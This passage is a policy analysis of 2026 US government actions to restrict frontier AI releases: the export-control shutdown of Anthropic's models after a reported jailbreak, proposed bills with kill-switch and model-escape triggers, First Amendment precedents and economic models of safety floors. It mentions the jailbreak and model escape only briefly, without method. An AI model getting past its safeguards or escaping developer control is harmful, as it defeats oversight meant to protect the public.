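Rep. Josh Gottheimer said the same day that the order's "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raised similar concerns, including that major developers might decline to take part and that the review might be too short to identify the risks.

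Shortly after the order, Anthropic gave the government a preview of its next public model, Fable 5. The model was essentially Mythos 5 with added safeguards. Only selected organisations could use Mythos 5 itself. Anthropic then released Fable 5. Within days, on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to stop the release and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

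The directive suspended access to both models for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no way to restrict Fable 5 to Americans, so it disabled both models for every customer. HSF Kramer describes the directive as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models.

Officials had received a report, apparently from Amazon, of a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards), and feared that the jailbreak would give unapproved users Fable 5's hacking abilities. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, one official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems, perhaps within a few weeks. The official also said that the administration had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause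 the release. If officials really expected attacks on government networks, it made sense to act before completing a long review.

The legal tool was poorly suited to this danger, because an American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign one. Transformer argues that officials wanted the model offline for everyone and knew Anthropic could comply only by shutting it down. Companies abroad also lost a product they relied on. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government over losing access.

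On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited set of vetted users. The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June and that Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Anthropic chose to work with officials rather than challenge the directive in court, so no judge ruled in its case on whether export law allowed the shutdown.

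OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned. It had planned to open the model to everyone, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners and told officials who they were. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

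The GPT-5.6 launch fits the definition of de facto licensing well, because OpenAI held the model back until officials were satisfied and no law is known to have required it to. In the Fable 5 shutdown, by contrast, the government used a binding order to suspend a model already on sale. OpenAI had good reason to treat a government request as an instruction after seeing a rival's model shut down with 90 minutes' notice.

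The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. It was still secret in October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Several senators had already written to the administration to ask for details.

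### The case against unpublished criteria

Adam Conner, who wrote both the October article and the Center for American Progress analysis, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He objects to the lack of public rules. Without them, he argues, a president could approve one company's model and hold back a competitor's, or give one political party early access to a new model before an election, and outsiders might never find out. These examples are hypothetical. The Center for American Progress is a liberal think tank that often opposes Trump.

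Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued, according to MeriTalk's *CRS Report Outlines Congressional Options in Anthropic Dispute*. By June, outsiders could not tell whether officials were responding to a dangerous jailbreak or punishing an opponent. If officials were responding to the jailbreak, published criteria would have helped them show it.

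Transformer, which favours government power to block dangerous models, called the result an arbitrary licensing system that operated only after release, with no formal tests or agreed thresholds. Some secrecy is still reasonable, since the details of a jailbreak would help criminals. But De Mooy wants the government to publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review, and it could also safely disclose how long the review lasts, who makes the decision and how to appeal.

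### The proposals before Congress

Congress is considering several ways to give the government clear authority. The table compares five bills and drafts with a draft that Anthropic wrote.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Deadline | What someone must show | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | Release or substantial modification of a covered model | NSA, whose recommendations the developer must generally carry out | 30 days, extendable by 30; release allowed if the review is late | NSA looks for serious cyber, chemical, biological or radiological dangers; no burden of proof reported | None reported |
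| Anthropic's draft | Imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | 72 hours for evaluators to report a risk; none reported for the judge | Government must show that the risk is foreseeable and imminent | None reported beyond the court process |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A dangerous incident involving a system that can cause catastrophic harm | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and the intelligence director | None in the sponsors' summary | Response must match the severity of the incident | None in the sponsors' summary |
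| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | Up to 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days, renewable, for a final one | Secretary must have "adequate evidence" | Hearing, then federal court |
| Senate draft | A model that the government judges unsafe | Federal government; exact powers unsettled | Unsettled | Developer may have to prove that it takes reasonable precautions | Federal court |
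| Sanders–Casar bill | Development, distribution or deployment of certain advanced models | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Development pauses until the regulator has rules and a review process | Compliance with safety rules yet to be written; superintelligence banned outright | None reported |

Only the Sanders–Casar bill is plainly a licensing law. The American AI Security Act comes close because a developer must submit its model and wait, but the agency cannot block a release by doing nothing. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Kill Switch Act and Anthropic's draft, a developer may proceed unless the government intervenes.

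The Senate draft is the hardest to classify. Its negotiators considered a "duty of care", under which the Commerce Secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). This could work almost like a licence if the Secretary demanded proof before every release, or like a safety inspection if demands were rare. The senators were also arguing over who would run the tests, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

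Under the FRONTIER Act, one of the two drafts with the clearest rules, officials could have imposed the June shutdown through a provisional order, and all 19 days would have fallen within the 45-day limit. They would have had to believe that the jailbreak created an imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in property damage, a much higher standard than concern about national security. Anthropic would have received the evidence and a hearing, but the ordinary court review would not yet have been available. The Secretary would not have had to publish the order, because the publication rule applies only to final orders.

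The act would make its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This is meant to prevent another improvised shutdown. An administration might avoid the rule by citing a different reason, such as ordinary espionage, and a court would then have to decide whether that was the real reason.

Anthropic's draft would make such a shutdown even harder. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, so the draft seems to exclude chemical and nuclear weapons. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a judge. The draft would also override some state AI laws. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety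 Bill to US lawmakers*.

Requiring a judge protects against political retaliation, and courts can issue emergency orders within hours. The high damage threshold is the greater obstacle. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents recently disclosed by leading laboratories caused losses above $1 billion or widespread deaths. The Commerce Department would therefore have to ask a judge to stop a model because of a kind of disaster that has not yet happened. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this rule because it lost its two best models for 19 days under a looser one, but that experience also showed why companies want an independent judge.

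The AI Kill Switch Act addresses whether the company can obey, which the others mostly leave aside. It would require developers to maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). In June Anthropic could switch its models off but could not separate American users from foreign ones, so a partial restriction became a total one. Requiring developers to maintain finer controls would make it easier for officials to choose a limited measure.

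Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act, the Sanders–Casar bill introduced in September and the American AI Security Act introduced on 10 November all remained in committee. The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties in November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Lieu planned to keep pushing the Kill Switch Act. Anthropic's text was still a private draft in early November. The Senate negotiators had published no text when their talks stalled in late September, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). Ted Cruz, one of the negotiators, has since said he hopes for agreement on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

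Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate, which suggests that he might veto a new law. If every member voted, Democrats would need the support of up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override a veto.

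## What courts have required of government licensing, from film boards to AI

A licensing law that survived a veto could still fail in court. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and American judges are most suspicious of prior restraint, government control of expression before publication. Blocking a newspaper article is a prior restraint, unlike awarding damages for libel after it is printed. If an AI model counts as expression, requiring a licence to release it is also a prior restraint.

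No American court has settled whether an AI model counts as protected speech. But courts spent half a century ruling on the state and city boards that licensed films, and those cases are the best guide to the procedure a judge would expect in AI licensing.

Other countries start from different rules than the United States. The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Britain and most of Europe, protects expression but allows states to license "broadcasting, television or cinema enterprises". It also permits restrictions that are necessary in a democratic society, for instance to protect public safety. A developer refused a licence there would probably argue that the refusal was disproportionate, and would find it harder to challenge licensing itself.

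### The film cases

Under a state law, Ohio's film board approved only films that it judged moral, educational or harmlessly amusing. A distributor challenged the law, and in *Mutual Film Corp. v. Industrial Commission of Ohio* (1915) the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it. The Court held that showing films was "a business, pure and simple", and not part of the press. For the next 37 years, the free-speech guarantee did little to limit film boards.

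The Supreme Court ended that in *Joseph Burstyn, Inc. v. Wilson* (1952). New York had withdrawn the licence for *The Miracle*, an Italian film about a peasant woman who believes she has met Saint Joseph, because officials found it "sacrilegious". The Court held that the First Amendment protects films, even those made for profit, and that a state can't ban one for sacrilege. It left open whether a state could license films under a clearly written law against obscenity.

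Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, then challenged the procedure. He showed *Revenge at Daybreak* without submitting it to Maryland's board, although the state conceded that the board would have approved it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) the Court reversed his conviction. It allowed states to demand films in advance, but only with three safeguards, which the official U.S. Reports summarises:

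1. The censor must prove that the Constitution does not protect the film.
2. Any restraint before a judge rules must be as short as possible and only preserve the status quo. Within a brief period fixed in advance, the censor must either grant the licence or go to court.
3. The court must reach a final decision promptly.

Maryland's law failed all three. In a separate opinion, Justice William Douglas wrote that he would go further and "put an end to all forms and types of censorship" (Cetient, *Freedman v. Maryland*).

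The Court applied the safeguards strictly. In *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack* (1968), it rejected Chicago's procedure, which allowed 50 to 57 days before the city had to go to court. The rules gave a court hearing priority but did not guarantee a prompt decision, according to the opinion on Justia.

Later that year, in *Interstate Circuit v. Dallas*, the Court extended its scrutiny to age limits. A Dallas board had classified the comedy *Viva Maria!* as unsuitable for people under 16. The Court struck down the ordinance as too vague because undefined terms such as "sexual promiscuity" let the board decide almost as it liked. The Court applied this reasoning even though the board was classifying films for children, not banning them outright. The film industry introduced its own ratings a few months later.

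### Applying the film safeguards to an AI licence

If the First Amendment covers AI models, many licensing proposals would need changes. The 30-day review in the earlier example, with its one 30-day extension, could last 60 days, longer than the period the Court rejected in Chicago. A judge might allow more time for an AI model because evaluating one may take weeks, while a censor can watch a film in two hours, but the government would have to justify the full length of the review.

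Delay in court could matter even more. Freedman's case took two years to reach the Supreme Court, according to MTSU's *Freedman v. Maryland*. A frontier model would be obsolete by then, so a developer that won would gain very little.

The burden of proof is the hardest part of *Freedman* to reconcile with licensing. Suppose the law allows at most one failure per 1,000 trials, and a model completes 1,000 trials without failing. By the earlier formula, its true failure rate could be as high as 3 in 1,000. A developer that had to prove its model safe would be refused a licence, but under *Freedman* the government would have to grant one because it could not prove the model unsafe.

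Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D* (since retitled *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*), conclude that courts would probably uphold a licensing scheme with adequate safeguards. They list the three safeguards from *Freedman* and add a clear standard. But they also describe licensing as a system in which companies must demonstrate safety, which conflicts with *Freedman*'s requirement that the government bear the burden of proof. Congress could reduce this conflict by requiring developers to hand over their test results, and letting regulators refuse a license if they withhold any, while making the government prove its case before a judge. Some models would still be released because the evidence was inconclusive.

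The proposals described earlier meet the film safeguards to very different degrees:

| Safeguard | Ordinary licence (30 days plus 30) | FRONTIER Act emergency order | Anthropic's draft | Federal framework with a classified threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, fixed period | Up to 60 days | Up to 45 days for a provisional order | No deadline reported for the judge | Up to 30 days; rules on extensions unpublished |
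| Burden on the government | No | Yes, but only "adequate evidence" | Yes | Unpublished |
| Prompt ruling by a judge | Only if the law adds one | Constitutional claims at any time; others after a final order | A judge decides from the start | No procedure published |
| Standard the developer can read | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Anthropic's draft comes closest to what courts have required of licensing because the government has to go to court before it can restrict a model. It is also the slowest to use in an emergency.

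Some licences need fewer of these protections. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), which concerned licences for sex shops and similar businesses, three justices said that a city need not go to court itself or carry the burden of proof when the licence does not depend on the content of expression. *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) went further, holding that rules on the time, place and manner of expression, such as permit requirements for large gatherings in parks, need clear standards and a route to court but not the *Freedman* procedure. By analogy, a licence condition on guarding model weights against theft would face a much easier test than a rule about what a model may tell users.

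### Secret standards and informal pressure

Unlike Dallas's vague ordinance, the government's classified cyber benchmark may be perfectly precise, and a judge could read it in private and check whether officials had followed it. But a developer's lawyers could hardly challenge a test they had not seen. De Mooy proposes that the government publish what triggers a review, allow release by default if the review runs out of time, and give the developer written reasons and an appeal to another authority.

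The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued in September 2026 for the text of the voluntary framework and its legal basis, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The White House answered that some tests could involve classified information and it would not necessarily publish the unclassified parts, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*. On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, including a seven-page framework dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

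The First Amendment can still apply to a scheme that is called voluntary. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had no power to ban books, but it sent distributors lists of objectionable titles and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The Supreme Court treated this as an unconstitutional system of prior restraint. The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 raised a similar issue. Officials approved early access customer by customer, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick personally pressed Sam Altman to get other agencies' agreement, according to SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* (2026). To win a First Amendment challenge on this basis, OpenAI would have to show that officials had coerced it, and a company that wants good relations with the government has little reason to try.

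### Code, weights and outputs

The closest precedents for AI come from encryption. In the early 1990s the government classed strong encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and would have had to register as an arms dealer and get a licence before publishing it online. He sued, and a federal judge ruled that code was speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, also found the licensing rules unconstitutional, partly because they lacked the *Freedman* safeguards. According to SAN, the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place because the government had loosened the rules in the meantime. The case therefore left no binding appellate ruling.

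Other courts protected code while allowing the government to regulate what it does. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, the version programmers read, because they use it to exchange ideas. It added that judges should consider the code's function when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs.

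Training code fits these cases well. Engineers write it in languages such as Python and discuss it with one another, so Mark and Scher expect courts to protect it. They think weights are different because people don't read billions of numbers to learn each other's ideas. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, likewise considers weights mainly instructions for a machine.

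The best argument for treating model weights as speech is that they embody human choices about expression. Anthropic trains its models on a written constitution describing the values they should have. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, compares this with *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court treated custom wedding websites as pure speech even though a business sold them. The argument is strong when officials object to a model's values, but weaker against a test for hacking ability, because Anthropic could publish and defend its constitution without releasing the weights.

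A model's outputs have the strongest claim to protection because people read them. In *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, Barthold (2026) relies on the public's right to receive information, whatever its source. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), for example, the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive foreign communist propaganda. Barthold also compares a developer's choices about training data and guardrails to an editor's.

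Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* responds that a chatbot can produce an opinion that its user and everyone at the company reject, so its output is hard to describe as one person communicating with another. This is a better response to the comparison with an editor than to the argument that readers have a right to receive information. Mark and Scher take a middle position, that a person who uses a model to write is speaking through a tool, but the model itself has no speech rights.

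Free-speech precedents give developers little help when a model acts instead of talking. An agent that breaks into a company's network uses text to do it, but it isn't communicating with anyone. In *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), the Second Circuit declined to treat trading software as protected speech when its customers were supposed to follow its signals mechanically. A licence that tested only for cyberattacks and weapons would therefore be much easier to defend than one that also covered manipulation or misinformation, because testing for those would require the government to judge what a model says.

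### How strong the government's reasons must be

A court could uphold a licence requirement even if models are expression. A rule based on the content of speech must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, a test called strict scrutiny. A content-neutral rule faces only intermediate scrutiny, which requires it to be substantially related to an important interest. Mark and Scher expect a licensing law to contain both kinds of rule. Checking whether a model explains how to make a pathogen, for example, depends on content because someone has to read the model's answers.

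They think such a check could survive strict scrutiny because of *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). In that case, the Supreme Court let the government stop a group from teaching peaceful dispute resolution to designated terrorist organisations, without proof that an attack was imminent. The case supports acting before a disaster, but it concerned direct help to named organisations. A developer that publishes a model offers it to everyone, and most users have no connection with terrorism, so a court could easily distinguish the two situations.

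Developers could also argue that safety training has side effects on speech. Training can change a model's political leanings, and researchers do not fully understand why. Mark and Scher reply that refusing to help with a biological weapon aims to prevent an act, whereas DeepSeek R1's refusal to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests suppresses a subject. A regulator could strengthen that reply by testing whether its requirements had changed a model's answers on politics.

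An outright ban would be harder to defend. When the government tried to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers in 1971, Justice Potter Stewart asked whether publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage", a test the government failed. In 1979 it persuaded a federal judge to block a magazine article about the design of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. If courts treated AI models as speech, a permanent ban on superintelligence, like the one in the Sanders–Casar bill, might have to meet a standard this strict, with evidence that mostly concerns systems that do not yet exist.

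*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle 2026) recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing regime for weights, even though it is unclear whether the First Amendment covers them. Published standards, deadlines and quick access to a judge would add little burden and would help protect the regime if courts decide that it does. Putting the burden of proof on the government is riskier, since it could force the government to allow the release of models that nobody has shown to be safe. Congress could limit that risk by shifting the burden only for rules about the content of a model's output, and leaving developers to prove that their security is adequate.

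### The 2026 litigation

By early December 2026, no American court had ruled on a restriction on releasing an AI model. The best opportunity for a ruling came in June, when Legion, a legal technology company, challenged the order that had shut down Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Legion dropped the case after the government withdrew the order, according to *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026).

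Legion's case might never have reached the free-speech question. A court can more simply strike down a restriction by finding that Congress never authorised it, which is why Mark and Scher think an AI licensing scheme would need a new law. The June order was legally an export licence requirement. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that export law reached that far, because customers send prompts and receive answers without obtaining the weights. The Commerce Department could reply that access lets foreign rivals distil the model. The essay finds that reply unconvincing because export rules do not treat "potential access" to a technology as releasing it.

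Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon produced rulings on military purchasing, not on the release of models. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin permanently blocked the company's designation as a supply-chain risk. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism and had denied it a fair procedure, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. In September a divided appeals court in Washington ruled against Anthropic in its other case, finding that national security justified excluding its Claude models from the Pentagon's supply chain, as reported in Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. A developer that was denied a licence on security grounds therefore could not count on a judge to examine the government's reasons closely.

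Replacing licences with disclosure rules would still leave some constitutional risk, because the First Amendment also limits the government's power to compel speech. xAI has challenged a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. A federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, and xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*.

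## How a safety floor changes competition: the economic models

A licensing law would set a floor on the safety of frontier AI models. Economists call a legal floor on product quality a minimum quality standard. In their models, such a standard can lower prices, drive out a competitor or reduce safety, depending on how firms compete and who benefits from higher quality.

### Why firms may offer too little safety

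A customer can judge a chatbot's writing in an afternoon, but not how often an AI agent will delete files or leak data over the next year. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, explained how hidden quality can drive good products out of a market. Suppose three companies sell agents that are worth $100, $60 and $20 a month to a customer and cost $70, $45 and $10 to supply. Customers who can't tell the agents apart will pay only the average value, $60. The company with the best agent would lose money at that price, so it leaves. The average then falls to $40, so the second company leaves too, and only the worst agent remains on sale.

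A floor that kept the $20 agent off the market would raise the average to $80, enough for both better companies to stay. Leland (1979), in *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing*, used this kind of reasoning to study licensing requirements and found that a floor helps in some markets, but that a profession or industry that sets its own floor would probably set it too high. A high floor keeps out competitors, so the firms already in the market can charge more. The same danger would arise if an AI regulator let the leading developers write its tests.

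A licence isn't necessarily worthwhile just because buyers can't see quality. In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Metzger found that under different assumptions about suppliers' costs, quality may not be too low and licensing may not help. Leland accepted that certification would probably work better than licensing, according to the blog Healthcare Economist. With certification, a customer who wants the $20 agent can still buy it.

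Reputation can also protect quality if it pays well enough. Suppose a developer could save $30 million once by cutting its testing, but customers would eventually notice and stop paying extra for its models. At an interest rate of 10%, the developer keeps testing only if its reputation earns at least $3 million a year. Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, showed that competition for market share can eliminate this premium. A price war could therefore make cutting tests profitable even for a firm that had tested well for years.

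Some harm falls on people who never bought the product. If a safeguard costs $20 million and prevents $5 million of expected harm to customers and $100 million to everyone else, even perfectly informed customers wouldn't pay enough for it. A legal floor can address both this externality and the problem of hidden quality, while better information can fix only the latter.

### Two firms that compete on quality and price

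Firms may also choose low quality even when buyers can see it. If two firms sell nearly identical products, they have to compete on price, so one may deliberately offer a worse product to avoid this. A floor limits how much the two products can differ in quality.

The standard model has a leader with quality H and a rival with quality L. Each buyer has a taste for quality, *t*, spread evenly from 0 to 1, and gains *t* × quality − price from a purchase. Production costs nothing for now. If the leader charges P and the rival charges *p*, a buyer is indifferent between them when:

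tH − P = tL − p, which gives t = (P − p)/(H − L)

Buyers with a stronger taste than this choose the leader. Among the rest, those with *t* above p/L choose the rival and the others buy nothing. Sales are therefore:

leader's sales = 1 − (P − p)/(H − L)

rival's sales = (P − p)/(H − L) − p/L

Each firm sets the price that maximises its own price × sales, given the other's price. The best choices are P = (H − L + p)/2 and p = PL/(2H), and solving them together gives:

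P = 2H(H − L)/(4H − L)

p = L(H − L)/(4H − L)

Both prices contain the quality gap, H − L. If the products were identical, the gap would be zero and competition would push both prices down to production cost, which is zero here.

Suppose the leader's quality is 1 and a new law makes the rival raise its quality from 0.25 to 0.5. Buyers' surplus is what the products are worth to buyers minus what they pay, and total surplus adds the firms' profits.

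| | Rival's quality 0.25 | Rival's quality 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's price | 0.40 | 0.286 |
| Rival's price | 0.05 | 0.071 |
| Share of buyers served | 80% | 86% |
| Leader's profit | 0.213 | 0.163 |
| Rival's profit | 0.013 | 0.020 |
| Buyers' surplus | 0.187 | 0.265 |
| Total surplus | 0.413 | 0.449 |

The leader already met the floor, yet it has to cut its price by more than a quarter because its rival's product is now a closer substitute. The rival charges more than before, but its product is twice as good, so buyers pay less per unit of quality. More people buy, and every buyer is better off.

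Ronnen (1991), in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, found these benefits in a fuller model where improving quality costs money and the leader can respond. He showed that a well-chosen floor raises total surplus even if quality doesn't benefit third parties. This is a stronger case for regulation than the usual one because it doesn't require buyers to be uninformed or third parties to be harmed.

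### What quality costs and who leaves the market

In the example, the floor raises the rival's profit, so it seems odd that the rival did not choose a higher quality on its own. Boccard and Wauthy (2004), in *Regulating Quality by Regulating Quantity*, use the same model and show that, if quality were free, the rival would choose 4/7, or about 0.57, without any law. A rival that stops at 0.25 must therefore face a cost of raising quality.

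In *Regulatory Standards Can Lead to Predation*, Lutz (2005) assumes that the cost of quality rises with its square and that the leader pays 1.5 times as much as its rival for the same quality. On the scale used here, the rival pays 0.085 × quality² and the leader pays 0.128 × quality². Without a floor, the leader chooses a quality of exactly 1 and the rival chooses exactly 0.25. The table shows what happens when the government imposes a floor of 0.5.

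| | No floor | Floor of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's quality | 1 | 1.07 |
| Leader's price | 0.40 | 0.325 |
| Rival's price | 0.05 | 0.076 |
| Share of buyers served | 80% | 85% |
| Leader's profit after quality costs | 0.085 | 0.036 |
| Rival's profit after quality costs | 0.008 | About 0 |
| Buyers' surplus | 0.187 | 0.272 |
| Total surplus | 0.280 | 0.308 |

The leader improves its product to widen the quality gap with its rival, as Ronnen predicted. The wider gap is also just enough for the rival to break even and stay in the market. If the leader had kept its quality at 1, the rival would have earned 0.0204 from sales and spent 0.0213 on quality.

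With a slightly higher floor, the rival would lose money at the bottom of the market. If it left, the leader would become a monopolist, lower its quality to about 0.98, raise its price to about 0.49 and serve only half of the buyers. Total surplus would fall to 0.244, less than with no floor. A regulator that misjudged the firms' costs by a few per cent could therefore turn a gain of 10% into a loss of 13%.

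Lutz describes a case in which the floor could drive out the leader, even though only the weaker rival had failed to meet it. Because the rival can produce quality more cheaply, it could raise its quality past the leader's, to about 1.46, and force the leader out. This result depends on the exact costs, so it is better read as a warning than as a forecast.

New firms face a similar limit. In Boccard and Wauthy's version, where firms pay to enter the market but not to raise quality, a newcomer with an entry cost of 0.01 could survive a floor of up to 0.89. With an entry cost of 0.02, that limit would fall to 0.67. The cost of applying for an AI licence would count as an entry cost, so a slow or expensive procedure would make a given safety requirement harder for newcomers to survive. Boccard and Wauthy usually prefer to cap the leader's sales, which guarantees the newcomer some customers and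 gives it a reason to offer high quality. For AI, such a cap would also keep some people from using the best model.

### When firms compete on quantity

In Ronnen's model, firms choose their qualities and then their prices. Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, has them choose how much to sell instead of what price to charge, and finds the opposite result, that even a mild floor reduces total surplus. Firms that have already limited their output compete less fiercely on price, so they have less reason to make their qualities so different, and the floor has less to correct.

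Napel and Oldehaver (2009), in *A Dynamic Perspective on Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, derive this result for the same kind of buyers and two firms with equal costs. If the leader's unregulated quality is 1, the rival chooses about 0.36. By their formulas, a floor of 0.5 has these effects:

| | No floor | Floor of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of buyers served | 72.5% | 71.5% |
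| Leader's profit | 0.077 | 0.058 |
| Rival's profit | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Buyers' surplus | 0.159 | 0.174 |
| Total surplus | 0.248 | 0.241 |

Buyers as a group still gain, but firms lose more than buyers gain. Buyers who care little about quality do worst, because some stop buying and others pay more for each unit of quality. Pezzino extends the quantity model to three identical firms and also finds that a floor raises average quality but reduces total surplus, at least if all three firms are domestic. If some are foreign, the country may gain overall, because foreign firms bear part of the lost profit.

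AI has features of both models. A developer orders chips and data centres long before it knows how many customers it will have. When computing capacity is scarce, the developer can't serve many more people by cutting its price, so the quantity model may fit better. Ronnen's model seems closer when developers have spare capacity, because a price cut can then quickly win customers.

A floor can also make it easier or harder for firms to collude secretly to keep prices high. Napel and Oldehaver, surveying earlier work, report that a floor can make collusion easier when firms compete on price, though this depends on whether quality raises fixed costs or the cost of each sale. In their own model, where firms compete on quantity, a floor makes collusion harder, and this benefit can outweigh the loss in Valletti's model. A competition authority would therefore need to watch the AI market whichever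 model fits.

### Reliability and catastrophic risk

These models apply well to reliability. A hospital will pay more for a system that makes fewer mistakes, and a bank will pay more for an agent that does not leak its records. This gives the leader a reason to stay ahead when the law forces its rivals to improve.

The same buyers get almost nothing extra from an AI model that refuses to help a stranger build a biological weapon, so a developer can't recover the cost of that kind of safety through a higher price. Without a floor, both firms in the economic model would spend as little on it as they could. A floor would raise their spending to exactly what the law required, and the leader would have no reason to move further ahead. The benefit would come from the deaths and damage avoided, which the tables above don't include.

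Even when safety means reliability, much of an AI model's value doesn't depend on it. Kuhn (2007), in *Minimum quality standards and market dominance in vertically differentiated duopoly*, assumes that every product has a baseline benefit regardless of its quality. In this model, a quality floor can reduce total surplus, and it helps only when the baseline benefit is small. Someone who mainly wants quick help with an essay may gain little from a very reliable model but lose access to a cheap one under a floor. A government could reasonably leave ordinary reliability to the market and still impose a strict floor for catastrophic risks.

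### A race to release

For catastrophic risk, the more relevant competition is often over how soon developers release their models. Testing delays a release, and customers may go to whichever developer releases first.

Suppose two developers share a market worth $100 million. For each week that one tests longer than the other, it loses $5 million in sales to its competitor. Without testing, each expects accidents to cost it $20 million. Every week of testing, up to ten weeks, reduces that cost by $2 million and reduces the expected harm to outsiders by $20 million. In millions of dollars, each developer earns:

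profit = 50 − 5 × (own weeks − competitor's weeks) − (20 − 2 × own weeks)

An extra week of testing costs a developer $5 million in sales and saves it only $2 million, whatever its competitor does. Neither developer tests, so each earns $30 million. If the law requires both to test for six weeks, neither falls behind, and each earns $42 million. Developers might therefore sincerely ask for a rule that they would not follow alone.

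The floor removes the gain from testing for less than six weeks, but developers still have no reason to test for longer. A developer that alone added a seventh week would lose $3 million overall, even though the extra week would spare outsiders $20 million. Both developers therefore test for exactly six weeks. If the law required seven, each would earn $2 million more, so both would prefer the stricter rule. The example leaves out what customers lose by waiting, which a regulator would have to weigh against the safety gain.

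The floor also has to bind everyone. A developer that secretly skipped its tests while its competitor complied would earn $60 million instead of $42 million. If cheats lose everything when caught, the regulator must catch at least 30% of them to make cheating unprofitable. An unlicensed foreign developer that skipped testing would also earn $60 million, leaving its licensed competitor with $12 million. This is the best version of the argument that licensing could give China the lead, and it depends on whether foreign models can reach the same customers.

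### When a floor makes products less safe

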